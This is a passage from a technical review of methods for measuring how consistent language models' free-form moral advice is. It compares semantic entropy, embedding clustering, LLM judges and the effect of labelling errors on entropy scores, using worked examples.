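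| You may tell your friend | You must tell your friend | 0.69 | 0 |

LGU separates cases that semantic entropy scores alike, and for moral answers the most useful difference is between giving a new reason and reversing the advice. Different reasons still affect LGU, however. Dong and colleagues describe compatible refinements as collapsing onto a shared root, but by their formulas this happens only when one refinement entails the other, so two answers that give independent reasons remain separate roots.

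As the last row shows, LGU treats a permission as a less detailed version of a duty, so a model that alternates between the two gets a perfect score. That alternation is a real inconsistency for someone deciding whether they are free to stay silent. An evaluator interested in obligation would have to label permissions and duties separately before computing LGU.

The tests used eight open models and four sets of factual questions. Each measure was scored on how well it predicted which answers were wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LGU's largest gain over semantic entropy was about 0.07. It ranked first on average, although it scored best in only about half of the 96 combinations of model, dataset and metric. The gains tended to be larger where one-way entailment was more common. Averaged over the models, 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension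 set, had at least one such entailment among their answers. If one-way entailment is this common even among trivia answers, it is probably at least as common among moral answers, which can include reasons and conditions.

Dong and colleagues also claim that LGU never does worse than semantic entropy, but their results include small exceptions. For the model Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, LGU scored 0.862 and semantic entropy 0.866, a difference well within the margin of error. They acknowledge that LGU cannot represent defeasible inference, where a conclusion holds unless something overrides it. This limit is more serious for ethics, because much moral advice has this form.

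### Comparing only what the question asks for

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) blame the NLI model itself. They divide every method of this kind into two steps, comparing pairs of answers and turning the comparisons into a score. In their view, researchers have put most of their effort into the scoring and used models built for other tasks to compare the answers.

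To show the problem, they collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". NLI models gave these pairs a mean similarity of only 0.29. Unlike an added reason, the extra words don't change the meaning, so the low score is a classifier error. The pairs were deliberately chosen to be hard, which may be why the result looks so much worse than Kuhn and colleagues' accuracy figures. Still, moral answers vary a great deal in length, and this kind of error would make a model look inconsistent when its answers were only longer on some runs.

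Hoche and colleagues replaced the NLI model with an encoder, which turns each answer into a vector, so that the angle between two vectors shows how similar the answers are. An ordinary encoder wouldn't have been enough. One gave a mean similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which the second answer was a copy of the first with the key fact changed. They therefore trained their own, in three steps:

1. They sampled several answers to each of a set of factual questions from one language model, and had another model mark each answer as correct or incorrect.
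2. They formed triplets from two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question.
3. They trained the encoder to place the two correct answers closer together than a correct and an incorrect one. It reads the question along with each answer.

The incorrect answers are usually on the same topic and often have the same sentence structure, so the encoder has to distinguish answers by the specific fact requested. Two answers share a cluster if their similarity is above 0.5.

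Hoche and colleagues put this encoder into seven existing measures and tested them on 18 combinations of model and dataset, some with questions about images. The encoder improved 120 of the 126 results. For semantic entropy, the average score for predicting wrong answers rose from 0.610 to 0.726. Comparing 20 answers to one question took about 0.03 seconds instead of 1.18, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of once per pair.

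The new encoder improved results consistently, but from a low baseline. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with an NLI model averaged 0.577 in Hoche and colleagues' tests, but scored between 0.82 and 0.91 in Dong and colleagues' tests. The new encoder raised Hoche and colleagues' figure to 0.840, about what Dong and colleagues had obtained with the NLI model. The two groups used different models and sampling settings, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gain from a better way of comparing answers depends heavily on how poorly the NLI model performs on a particular set of answers.

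Such an encoder would be useful for moral answers because it could ignore length and incidental remarks and respond only to the recommendation. Ten answers that advise telling for ten different reasons might then form one cluster instead of ten. But the training method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. In a dilemma where telling and staying silent are both permissible, a grader could mark both as correct, and training on such pairs would teach the encoder to treat opposite advice as equivalent.

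An evaluator could avoid this by replacing the labels "correct" and "incorrect" with labels for whether two answers recommend the same action. The encoder would then measure how consistent the recommended actions are, and differences in the reasons would not affect the score. Someone would first have to label enough moral answers by action to train it, including conditional answers and those that recommend nothing.

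## Grouping answers by embedding similarity

Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder, but an evaluator can also download one. A sentence encoder splits an answer into tokens and computes a vector for each token that also reflects the words around it. It then combines these vectors, usually by averaging, into one vector for the whole answer, called the answer's embedding. An embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody chose a meaning for any of them. During training, developers give the encoder pairs of texts and adjust it until texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

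For two embeddings **a** and **b** with $D$ numbers each, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_Db_D}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf b\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\mathbf a\rVert$ is the length of **a**. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and their cosine distance is 0.04.

### From distances to clusters

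Agglomerative clustering starts with single answers and merges them:

1. Put each answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two clusters that are closest together.
3. If the distance between them is below a chosen cut, merge them and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 needs a rule for measuring the distance between clusters with several answers. Single linkage uses the closest pair of answers, one from each cluster. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all such pairs.

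DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for crowded regions, has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of neighbours:

1. For each answer, count the answers within the radius, including the answer itself. If the count reaches the minimum, call it a core answer.
2. Put core answers that lie within the radius of each other in one cluster, along with any that they reach through a chain of other core answers.
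3. Add every remaining answer that lies within the radius of a core answer to that answer's cluster.
4. Label whatever is left as noise.

Suppose answer A recommends telling the friend now, B recommends telling them after giving the partner a few days, and C recommends leaving the decision to the partner. The cosine distances are 0.12 between A and B, 0.16 between B and C, and 0.27 between A and C. With a cut of 0.20, agglomerative clustering first merges A and B. Single linkage then adds C because it is 0.16 from B, so the entropy is zero. Complete linkage uses the 0.27 between A and C and keeps C separate, so the entropy is 0.64 nats. DBSCAN with a radius of 0.20 and a minimum of two points also puts all three in one cluster, because B connects A and C. Single linkage and DBSCAN can therefore group answers that recommend different things if a chain of small differences connects them.

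Both procedures use all the distances, so unlike the entailment algorithm, they don't depend on the order of the answers, except for ties and a few borderline cases. But DBSCAN can label answers as noise, and the entropy depends on how those answers are counted. Among the ten answers about the unfaithful partner, the single "it depends" would probably be noise. The entropy is 1.31 nats if that answer gets its own cluster and ln 3, or 1.10 nats, if it is dropped. If the minimum were four, no group of three could contain a core answer, so all ten answers might be noise. With so few answers, the minimum can hardly be more than two.

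The main advantage of embeddings over entailment is speed, as with Hoche and colleagues' encoder. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (2024), estimate that comparing every pair among 1,000 texts takes about 4.5 hours with a classifier that reads two texts at a time, and about 4.5 minutes with embeddings. Under the same assumptions, embeddings would save about one second per question when there are ten answers to compare, which matters only to an evaluator with many questions.

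However, the evaluator has to choose a radius or a cut. Unlike an entailment label, a distance of 0.20 has no meaning of its own, and the right value depends on the encoder. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For the least similar pairs, most encoders gave cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 family gave values between 0.6 and 1. A cut that suits one encoder could therefore merge unrelated sentences under another. Small changes to the cut also matter. In the example with A, B and C, lowering it from 0.20 to 0.15 raises the single-linkage entropy from zero to 0.64 nats.

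### Embedding Semantic Entropy

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, use neither of these procedures. Their method tries several numbers of clusters and picks one by how compact and well separated the clusters are:

1. Put the question in front of each answer, encode the result and scale each vector to length 1. If all the vectors are practically identical, put every answer in one cluster and stop.
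2. For each number of clusters from two upwards, run K-medoids. This procedure picks that many answers as centres (medoids) and assigns every answer to the nearest one, choosing the medoids so that the distances are small.
3. Reject a partition if the average distance to the medoid exceeds a threshold $\tau$ in any of its clusters.
4. Score the remaining partitions with the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters with the distance between them. Stop adding clusters when the index hardly improves any more, as judged by a second threshold, $\gamma$. If it never levels off, take the partition with the best index.

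The evaluator then computes the entropy over the clusters, weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The evaluator can read each cluster's medoid to see what the cluster represents.

The tests used four open models with about seven billion parameters each and five question sets, covering trivia, web searches, reading comprehension, arithmetic and biomedicine. None covered morality, and the models were told to answer as briefly as possible. The baselines included semantic entropy with an NLI model, its discrete version, the entropy over ungrouped answers, and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true.

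The new method was the best or tied for best predictor of wrong answers in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but the margins were small. Its published scores average 0.791 over all 20 combinations, compared with 0.786 for semantic entropy with an NLI model, and the standard deviations of the individual scores are mostly 0.02 to 0.04. The tuning also favoured the new method, because Raveendran and colleagues chose $\tau$ and $\gamma$ separately for each combination to maximise the score they reported, though they used cross-validation. The results are good evidence that embeddings can replace entailment for short factual answers, but weak evidence that embeddings are better.

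Tuning the method requires labels marking which answers are correct. Contested moral questions lack such labels, so an evaluator would again have to substitute human labels marking which answers agree with each other.

The method also never returns a single cluster unless all the embeddings are practically identical, because its search starts at two clusters. This probably does little harm with trivia, where many answers become the same string once the method removes capital letters and articles. But ten paragraphs that all recommend telling the friend at once would never be identical, so the method would split them. A perfectly consistent model could therefore never score zero, and an evaluator would have to add a separate test for whether one cluster is enough.

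The tuned thresholds also suit very short answers. The average $\tau$ was between 0.11 and 0.23, depending on the model. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so an answer at these distances from its medoid has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.99 or 0.97. Two paragraphs that give the same advice in different words may well be less similar than that.

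### Same topic, opposite advice

An encoder that responds mainly to topic will put "tell her" and "do not tell her" close together, because they concern the same people and the same secret and share most of their words. This is often useful when searching a collection for texts on a subject, but it makes the encoder unsuitable for measuring moral consistency, where the answers that most need separating are those that give opposite advice on the same topic.

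Cao illustrates the problem with the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", its negation, and a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the headline. Across nine encoders, the paraphrase's similarity ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation's from 0.93 to 0.97. Eight encoders scored the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

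In a larger test with eight encoders, Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated and added a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. For pairs rated almost equivalent, the encoders placed the second sentence closer to the first than the negation was in about 77% of cases. For pairs rated roughly equivalent, with some details missing or different, the negation was closer in about 52% of cases.

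The 52% figure is probably the better guide to moral answers, because two answers that give the same advice usually differ in their reasons or details. If a reversal is closer than a loose agreement about half the time, no cutoff can separate the two. Cao's sentences were not moral advice, but there is little reason to expect encoders to handle "not" better in ethical sentences. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) reports the same pattern in a small set of biomedical sentences, where negated pairs were on average more similar than pairs experts had rated as highly similar.

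Ghafouri and colleagues studied arguments closer to ethics, taken from Kialo, a website where people argue for and against claims, for example that governments should abolish the death penalty. Using the popular encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, they computed cosine similarities for pairs of arguments on the same side and pairs on opposite sides. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities was 0.004, where zero means that the distributions are identical.

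If both distributions were bell curves of equal width, the divergence of 0.004 would mean that the best possible cutoff sorts about 52% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. NV-Embed-v1, a much larger encoder built on a language model, also failed to separate the two kinds of pair. The task is hard because two arguments on the same side can give quite different reasons, but free-form moral answers present the same difficulty.

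The researchers then trained the encoder on other Kialo debates to place agreeing arguments close together and opposing ones far apart. On debates it had not seen, the divergence rose to 0.44, which by the same calculation means about 68% of pairs were sorted correctly. This was a large improvement, but about a third of pairs were still sorted incorrectly. More thorough retraining raised the divergence to about 0.7 but made the encoder worse at measuring general similarity. Its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.83 to 0.71 and 0.63 in the two settings with the highest divergence, compared with 0.80 after the lighter training.

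Ghafouri and colleagues also searched 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress for ones similar to "Abortion is healthcare", treating a match from a Democrat as agreement. With the original encoder, 98 of the 129 matches (76%) came from Democrats, but one of the closest was a Republican's tweet that abortion is "NOT healthcare". With the retrained encoder, the same similarity cutoff gave only 47 matches, 91% of them from Democrats. Retraining had changed the scale of the similarities, so anyone who switches to a stance-aware encoder has to choose the cutoff again.

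Cao's remedy takes less work and leaves the encoder unchanged. It weights each number in an embedding, giving more weight to those that help separate paraphrases from negations. In the test, an encoder had to pick the true paraphrase out of three sentences full of negations and antonyms, so guessing would score 33%. With weights learned from only 200 examples, the average accuracy of the eight encoders rose from 59% to 74%. The best encoder, built on a language model with seven billion parameters, went from 82% to 87%. Two others built on language models started at 55% and 59%, so that design does not guarantee high accuracy. An evaluator could learn the weights from 200 moral answers, each written with a paraphrase and a reversal. That would at least handle explicit negations, though not answers such as "stay out of it" that oppose telling without the word "not".

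Reducing each answer to its recommended action before encoding it would remove some of the irrelevant text. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, did this with 300 moral scenarios by having a language model summarise what the person in each had done, then clustering the embeddings of the summaries. The clusters matched the six intended actions well, scoring up to 0.90 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The wording of the summary request affected the results, and one-word summaries worked worse.

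This is direct evidence from moral texts, but the six actions, which included euthanasia, theft and illegal protest, were mostly different topics. The result shows that embeddings can sort moral texts by subject once irrelevant detail is removed. Grouping answers to a single question is a different task, because "tell the friend" and "don't tell the friend" are about the same topic however short the summaries are.

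### Why a high similarity needs a baseline

Answers to the same question share a topic, so they will have similar embeddings whether or not they agree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampling 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. The average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request.

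Answers paired at random from the whole collection were much less similar, with values between 0.1 and 0.2. But random pairs mostly answer different requests, and Jiang and colleagues warn that this range only indicates the scale and isn't a matched baseline. A stricter comparison uses different models' answers to the same request, which had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. If one model's answers have a similarity of 0.82 to each other, they may be no more alike than answers from two different companies' models. The requests were largely creative, so the exact values may not carry over to moral questions.

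For moral consistency, the natural baseline is the similarity between answers to the same question that give opposite advice. An evaluator can get such answers by instructing a model to argue each side. If $s$ is the average similarity of the answers under test and $b$ is the baseline, a simple adjustment is

$$\text{adjusted similarity} = \frac{s-b}{1-b},$$

which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers no more alike than opposites. A raw similarity of 0.85 becomes 0.82 with a baseline of 0.15, as for random pairs, but only 0.25 with a baseline of 0.80.

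### Average similarity without clusters

Some evaluators skip clustering and report the average similarity over all pairs of answers, or one minus that average as a measure of inconsistency. This score doesn't require choosing a cut and can register partial agreement, but it isn't an entropy, and it has every weakness of the similarities. Suppose answers with the same advice have a similarity of 0.95 and answers with opposite advice 0.90. Ten answers that all agree then have an average similarity of 0.95, and ten answers split five and five, which is as inconsistent as two options allow, still average 0.92.

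Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used a score of this kind in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They described a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked five models what the president should do. Lives were at stake in these decisions, though the prompts didn't ask for a moral verdict. Each simulation produced 20 free-form answers, which make 190 pairs.

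The researchers first tried two-way entailment. Nearly every pair of answers came out neutral in both directions, so almost every answer got its own cluster, and the scores were too high to show any difference between models. The relaxed rule didn't help. These results confirm, on real decisions, that whole paragraphs of advice rarely entail one another.

They used BERTScore instead, which compares texts token by token. It matches each token in one text with the token in the other whose embedding is most similar, and averages these similarities. It then does the same in the opposite direction and combines the two averages. They rescaled this score and subtracted it from one, so that inconsistency is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated texts.

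To interpret the scores, Shrivastava and colleagues had a language model edit answers to general-knowledge questions. Average inconsistency was 0.08 when it replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when it reordered clauses or sentences, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the structure. They therefore treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. All five models exceeded that level in the crisis, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. The three OpenAI models tested alongside GPT-4 at several temperatures also exceeded it, and even at a temperature of 0.2 the answers varied more than rewording would explain. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the method is now of more interest than the ranking.

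The calibration is sensible, but it omits the comparison evaluators most need to interpret a score, which is how much separately written answers typically differ when they make the same recommendation. Every edited text was a close copy of an original, whereas two separately sampled answers differ in wording throughout, even if they give the same advice. In one published pair, both GPT-4 answers recommend diplomacy through the United Nations and stronger defences for the same naval task force, but they differ on details such as a hotline and the use of non-lethal force. Their inconsistency score is 0.73, about twice the average for texts edited to change their meaning. A score above 0.25 may therefore indicate little more than independent wording.

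## Language-model judges and errors in reading a stance

Embedding similarity and BERTScore each combine every difference between two answers into one number, so the evaluator can't tell them to ignore details such as the naval hotline and compare only the recommendations. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether answers agree, group them or label them, can follow such an instruction. The evaluator can state the unit of comparison in ordinary words, such as "same recommended action, whatever the reasons". But judges make mistakes, and the evaluator can't tell from the entropy alone whether an answer was inconsistent or misread.

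### Three ways to use a judge

The most direct way to use a language-model judge is to show it two answers and ask whether they agree. Farquhar and colleagues did a version of this when they used GPT-3.5 to test entailment. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and the judge may reply differently when the two answers swap places, so a careful evaluator makes 90 calls. As with an NLI model, the replies may not be transitive. If they aren't, no partition fits them all, and the evaluator has to overrule at least one.

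Some of these clashes come from the question the judge is asked. If the question is only whether two answers are compatible, the judge can match a vague answer with two others that conflict with each other, as the relaxed entailment rule can. Asking whether two answers give the same recommendation avoids some of these clashes, but only if the evaluator also specifies which details, such as timing, must match.

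The evaluator can instead put all ten answers into one prompt and ask for the groups. This takes a single call and produces a partition as long as the judge places every answer exactly once. However, there are 115,975 ways to partition ten answers, and the judge may return a different one if the evaluator shuffles the answers or reruns the prompt. How similar two answers must be to share a group may also depend on the other answers in the prompt. If all ten answers recommend telling, the judge may separate them by timing, but if three recommend silence, it may group the other seven together despite the same differences in timing.

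The third use is stance extraction. A stance is the verdict or recommendation an answer gives, apart from its reasons. The judge uses one call per answer to assign it a stance from a fixed list, such as "tell", "don't tell", "depends" and "no answer". Answers with the same label share a cluster, so a single run always produces a partition. However, the judge can label the same answer differently on a second run, or give different labels to two answers with practically the same meaning.

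| | Pairs | Whole set | Stance labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for ten answers | 45, or 90 in both orders | 1 | 10 |
| Possible contradictions | Order within a pair; three pairs that fit no partition | A new partition after shuffling or rerunning | A new label for the same answer on a rerun |
| What the evaluator must define | When two answers match | How fine the groups should be | The list of stances |

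Comparing answers in pairs requires more judgments than labeling each answer's stance, but it makes some errors visible. Suppose ten answers all agree and the judge gets each pair right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all 45 replies are right is only about 10%, but a single wrong reply is easy to spot because it is inconsistent with the other 44. A wrong stance label creates no such inconsistency, so the evaluator won't notice it without reading the answer or running the judge again.

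Scherrer and colleagues' survey has 680 ambiguous scenarios. With ten answers to each, an evaluator would need 30,600 model calls to judge every pair of answers once, 6,800 to label each answer's stance, or 680 to group all ten answers to a scenario at once. Generating the answers may take more compute than judging them. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses fixed choices because its design requires millions of responses, and open-ended ones would be much longer.

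### A medical example of whole-set grouping

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, give a well-documented example of grouping a whole set of answers in one prompt. They tested whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion changes how accurately and how confidently language models answer questions from the US medical licensing exam. Most of the experiments were multiple choice, but for one part they rewrote the questions as open-ended, collected free-text answers from three models and had GPT-5-mini group them.

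The prompt gives GPT-5-mini a question and all the answers to it. The judge must group answers that express the same core clinical idea, such as the same diagnosis, drug or management plan, and ignore differences in wording, level of detail and added explanation. Much of the prompt concerns the form of the output, with rules that every answer must appear in exactly one cluster and that the judge must not invent new answers.

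Even this prompt is ambiguous. The judge must group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, but separate answers that recommend different drugs. Metoprolol and atenolol are different drugs in the same class, so both instructions apply. A prompt for moral answers would have the same problem with "tell your friend now" and "tell your friend after speaking to the partner" unless it specified whether timing matters.

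Testoni and Calixto checked a random sample of 50 clusters by hand to verify that the answers within each were similar in meaning. This check can find answers that the judge wrongly grouped together, but not answers it wrongly separated, because it doesn't compare clusters with one another, and a cluster with only one answer passes automatically. This is a serious gap for a consistency score, since wrong splits make a consistent model look inconsistent. The paper also reports 89% agreement between GPT-5-mini and a clinician, but on the separate task of judging whether answers were medically correct.

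They did not attempt a larger validation, partly because they think several partitions of the same answers can be valid, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction. They also think semantic entropy requires only a reasonable partition. The first claim is surely right, and probably even more so for moral answers. Whether any reasonable partition is enough depends on how the evaluator uses the score. For the ten answers about the unfaithful partner, one reasonable partition has four clusters and an entropy of 1.31 nats. Another puts all six answers in favour of telling together, which lowers the entropy to 0.90 nats.

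That difference matters less when an evaluator compares two conditions, provided that the judge groups answers equally finely in both. Testoni and Calixto measured confidence as one minus the normalised entropy, and found that GPT-5.1's confidence fell by 2.3 percentage points when the question described the patient as homosexual. With ten answers and a divisor of ln 10, wrongly splitting one answer from an otherwise unanimous set lowers confidence by about 14 points. Such errors could therefore explain the whole drop only if they affected roughly one more question in every six when the description was present. That seems unlikely, so the result probably doesn't depend on exactly how the judge grouped the answers.

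### Mapping replies to two actions

Scherrer and colleagues' survey, called MoralChoice, is an early moral example of labelling answers before computing entropy. Each scenario came with two possible actions, and the researchers had to decide which action each reply had chosen. They defined the probability of an action as the total probability of all texts that express a preference for it. Nobody can list all those texts, so they estimated the probability from $M$ sampled replies:

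$$\hat p(a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb 1\,[\,g(s_i)=a\,].$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th reply and $g$ is the function that maps a reply to an action, so the formula gives the share of replies mapped to action $a$. The entropy of these shares is what they call action entropy, and they identify it with Kuhn and colleagues' semantic entropy. The procedure had four steps:

1. Put each scenario into six question forms, using three templates and presenting the two actions in both orders.
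2. Sample ten replies per form for an ambiguous scenario and five for a clear-cut one.
3. Map each reply to an action. Look first for an exact match with an expected answer, then for a match with common variations, and finally for a match after reducing words to their stems.
4. Compute the entropy for each form, and also the entropy of the shares averaged over all six forms.

The mapping was easy because the replies were short. The templates required models to reply only with A or B, repeat one of the two actions exactly, or answer yes or no. For most models, only about 1% of replies were invalid. A paragraph of advice is much harder to map this way, since it usually mentions both actions. Scherrer and colleagues note that a clustering method or a prompted language model could replace the rules, and an LLM judge that labels stances is an example of the latter.

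They excluded invalid replies, and if a model gave no valid reply to a question form, they set the probability of each action to 0.5. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and chooses the first action once, its entropy for that form is therefore zero, which means perfect consistency. If it refuses all ten times, its entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two actions. Invalid replies were rare, so this probably had little effect on most of their results, but it could distort the scores of a model that often refuses.

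Their published entropies also need converting from bits to nats. They describe an entropy of 0.7 as roughly an 80–20 split between the two actions, which is correct in bits (logarithms to base 2). The same split has an entropy of 0.50 in nats.

### How a judge can misread an answer

A judge has to interpret free-form advice to assign it a stance, and it can go wrong in several ways. The simplest case is a hedged answer that the judge has to label yes or no. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models for a paragraph of arguments about questions such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. They then had Meta's open model Llama 3 decide which of the listed answers the paragraph was biased towards. Usually the only options were "support" and "oppose".

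A judge that must label each answer yes or no has no correct label for a balanced one. Suppose a model always replies that telling the friend depends on what the friend would want. If the judge picks yes or no at random, the entropy is about 0.69 nats. If it always picks yes, the entropy is zero, and the model looks the same as one that always recommends telling. Moore and colleagues added a neutral option and found no significant change in consistency, which suggests that forcing a choice had little effect on their overall scores, though it may still have changed the results for individual questions.

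A judge can also misread negation. "I wouldn't keep this from your friend" recommends telling, but a judge that misses the "wouldn't" will take it as advice to stay silent. The reversal can also be in the question, as when one paraphrase asks whether to keep quiet while the others ask whether to tell. Moore and colleagues handled such reversals by recording in advance what each answer meant for the topic. For example, answering yes to a question about supporting factory farming counted as opposing animal rights.

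Advice also often includes the view it rejects. An answer might begin, "Many people would tell you to stay out of it, and they have a point, because you could lose the friendship," and recommend telling only in its last sentence. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening will assign the wrong stance. The evaluator can reduce this risk by asking the judge to copy the sentence containing the recommendation before labelling the answer, which also makes the labels easier to check.

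Refusals are easy to confuse with disclaimers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with claims about the economy, society, religion and sex. The models often failed to choose one of the four options when the prompt didn't tell them to. The researchers read 100 of these invalid replies and found that the model stressed it couldn't express an opinion in 95% of them, but only 6% were refusals. Another 63% gave arguments for both sides, and 22% argued for just one.

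A judge that treats "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" as a refusal would therefore mislabel most of these replies. When Scherrer and colleagues tested their prompts, some replies also began with a disclaimer and then stated a preference. People also find the distinction difficult. Röttger and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 18 of the 100 replies, and in ten of those cases one called the reply a refusal and the other did not.

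The last kind of error comes from the judge's own moral leanings. A judge may read a vague answer as the advice it would have given. For example, one judge might label "Do what a good friend would do" as advice to tell, and another might label it as advice to stay silent. Testoni and Calixto warn that LLM judges may have biases for or against particular social groups, and Moore and colleagues warn that their judges may systematically miss certain features of a text. Neither team measures how often a judge's moral views affect its labels.

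An evaluator could test this by having two judges that give opposite advice on a dilemma label the same set of vague answers, then comparing their labels. If each judge tends to label the answers as giving the advice it would give, its moral view is affecting its labels. This effect is harder to detect when one model is both judge and test subject, as Llama 3 was in Moore and colleagues' study, because the judge's leanings are then likely to match those of the answers.

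### Measured error rates

Röttger and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence on value-laden answers. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write short texts about the 62 statements, such as a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-4 then labelled each text as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing or neither. Two of the researchers labelled 200 of the texts themselves, and a third helped settle the five they disagreed on. GPT-4's labels matched the human ones on all 100 texts by GPT-3.5 and 99 of the 100 by Mistral.

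However, these texts were unusually easy to label because the prompts required a clear stance. Only ten of the 200 were "neither", so the test provides little evidence about accuracy on hedges and refusals. Labelling every text "disagree" would have been right 79% of the time. A single error in 200 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%.

Even 99% accuracy may be too low for some measures of consistency. Röttger and colleagues had ten texts per statement from each model, and counted the statements that drew agreement in at least one text and disagreement in another. They found 10 such statements for Mistral and 13 for GPT-3.5. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of ten labels is wrong is 9.6%. If the errors swap agreement and disagreement, a model that never changed its stance could appear to contradict itself on about six of the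 62 statements. Some of Mistral's ten may therefore be labelling errors. The count for GPT-3.5 seems more reliable, since the check found no errors in its texts.

Moore and colleagues' validation is weaker because it compares judges only with each other. Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus labelled the same paragraphs, with a median Fleiss' kappa of about 0.7. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.7 means that two judges give the same label 85% of the time, which would happen if each judge independently made errors about 8% of the time. With three equally common labels, they would agree 80% of the time.

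The 8% is only a rough guide to accuracy. The true error rate could be higher, because the three judges still count as agreeing when they all misread a paragraph in the same way. It could also be lower for the most accurate judge.

Such errors might partly explain their finding that models were generally somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice, since only the open-ended answers needed a judge. The difference was largest for two models that answered in Chinese and Japanese, where Llama 3 might be expected to make more mistakes. However, Moore and colleagues found no significant differences in the judges' consistency between countries or languages, which is some evidence against this explanation.

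Agreement between judges can also depend heavily on which model's answers they are labelling. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it was much lower for the Qwen models. Agreement between people limits what an evaluator can verify in practice. When people disagree on a third of the labels, as they did with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's five-way verdicts, an evaluator can't establish that a judge is 95% accurate.

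Röttger, Moore and their colleagues used judges from 2023 and 2024, and current models probably misread clear answers less often. Better judges won't help as much with answers that have no clear stance, since those answers may have no correct label.

### What random errors do to the entropy

Suppose every answer to a question has the same stance, and the judge assigns the opposite label to a random 5% of them. The labels are then expected to be split 95 to 5, and the entropy of that split is

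$$H=-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln 0.05\approx 0.199\text{ nats}.$$

With an error rate of 10%, the entropy is 0.325 nats. The model's true entropy is zero in both cases, so the whole score comes from the judge's errors.

With ten answers, the score for a single question is usually either zero or much higher than 0.199. At an error rate of 5%, all ten labels are correct about 60% of the time, which gives an entropy of zero. Exactly one label is wrong about 32% of the time, which gives 0.325 nats. The average over many questions is about 0.15 nats.

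These errors can be as large as the differences researchers want to measure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's normalised entropies for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 correspond to about 0.07 and 0.25 nats. Those models chose from a fixed list of verdicts, so no judge was involved. A judge with a 5% error rate could give a perfectly consistent model a higher entropy than GPT-4.1's.

The effect is much smaller for models that are already inconsistent. The following table gives the entropy, in nats, of the expected label split for different true splits between two stances.

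| True share of the less common stance | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.199 | 0.325 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.405 | 0.471 |
| 30% | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.641 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Random errors by the judge make models look more alike, mostly by raising the entropy of the consistent ones. With an error rate of 10%, the entropy gap between a model that never changes its stance and one that changes it 10% of the time shrinks from 0.325 to 0.146 nats.

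If the evaluator knows the error rate, the effect can be removed. Let $p$ be the true share of one stance, $p'$ its share among the labels, and $e$ the probability that a label is wrong. The labels for this stance include the answers that have it and are labelled correctly, plus the answers that have the other stance and are labelled wrongly:

$$p'=p(1-e)+(1-p)e .$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{p'-e}{1-2e}.$$

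Suppose 20% of the labels are "don't tell" and the error rate is 5%. The corrected share is 0.15 / 0.90, or about 17%, and the entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.45 nats. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction assumes that there are only two stances, so the evaluator has to deal with hedges and refusals first. It also assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction and that its errors are independent of one another. The error rate must be below 50% and must be measured on answers like those under test. A rate measured on short texts with a clear stance, like those of Röttger and colleagues, would be too low for long, hedged advice.

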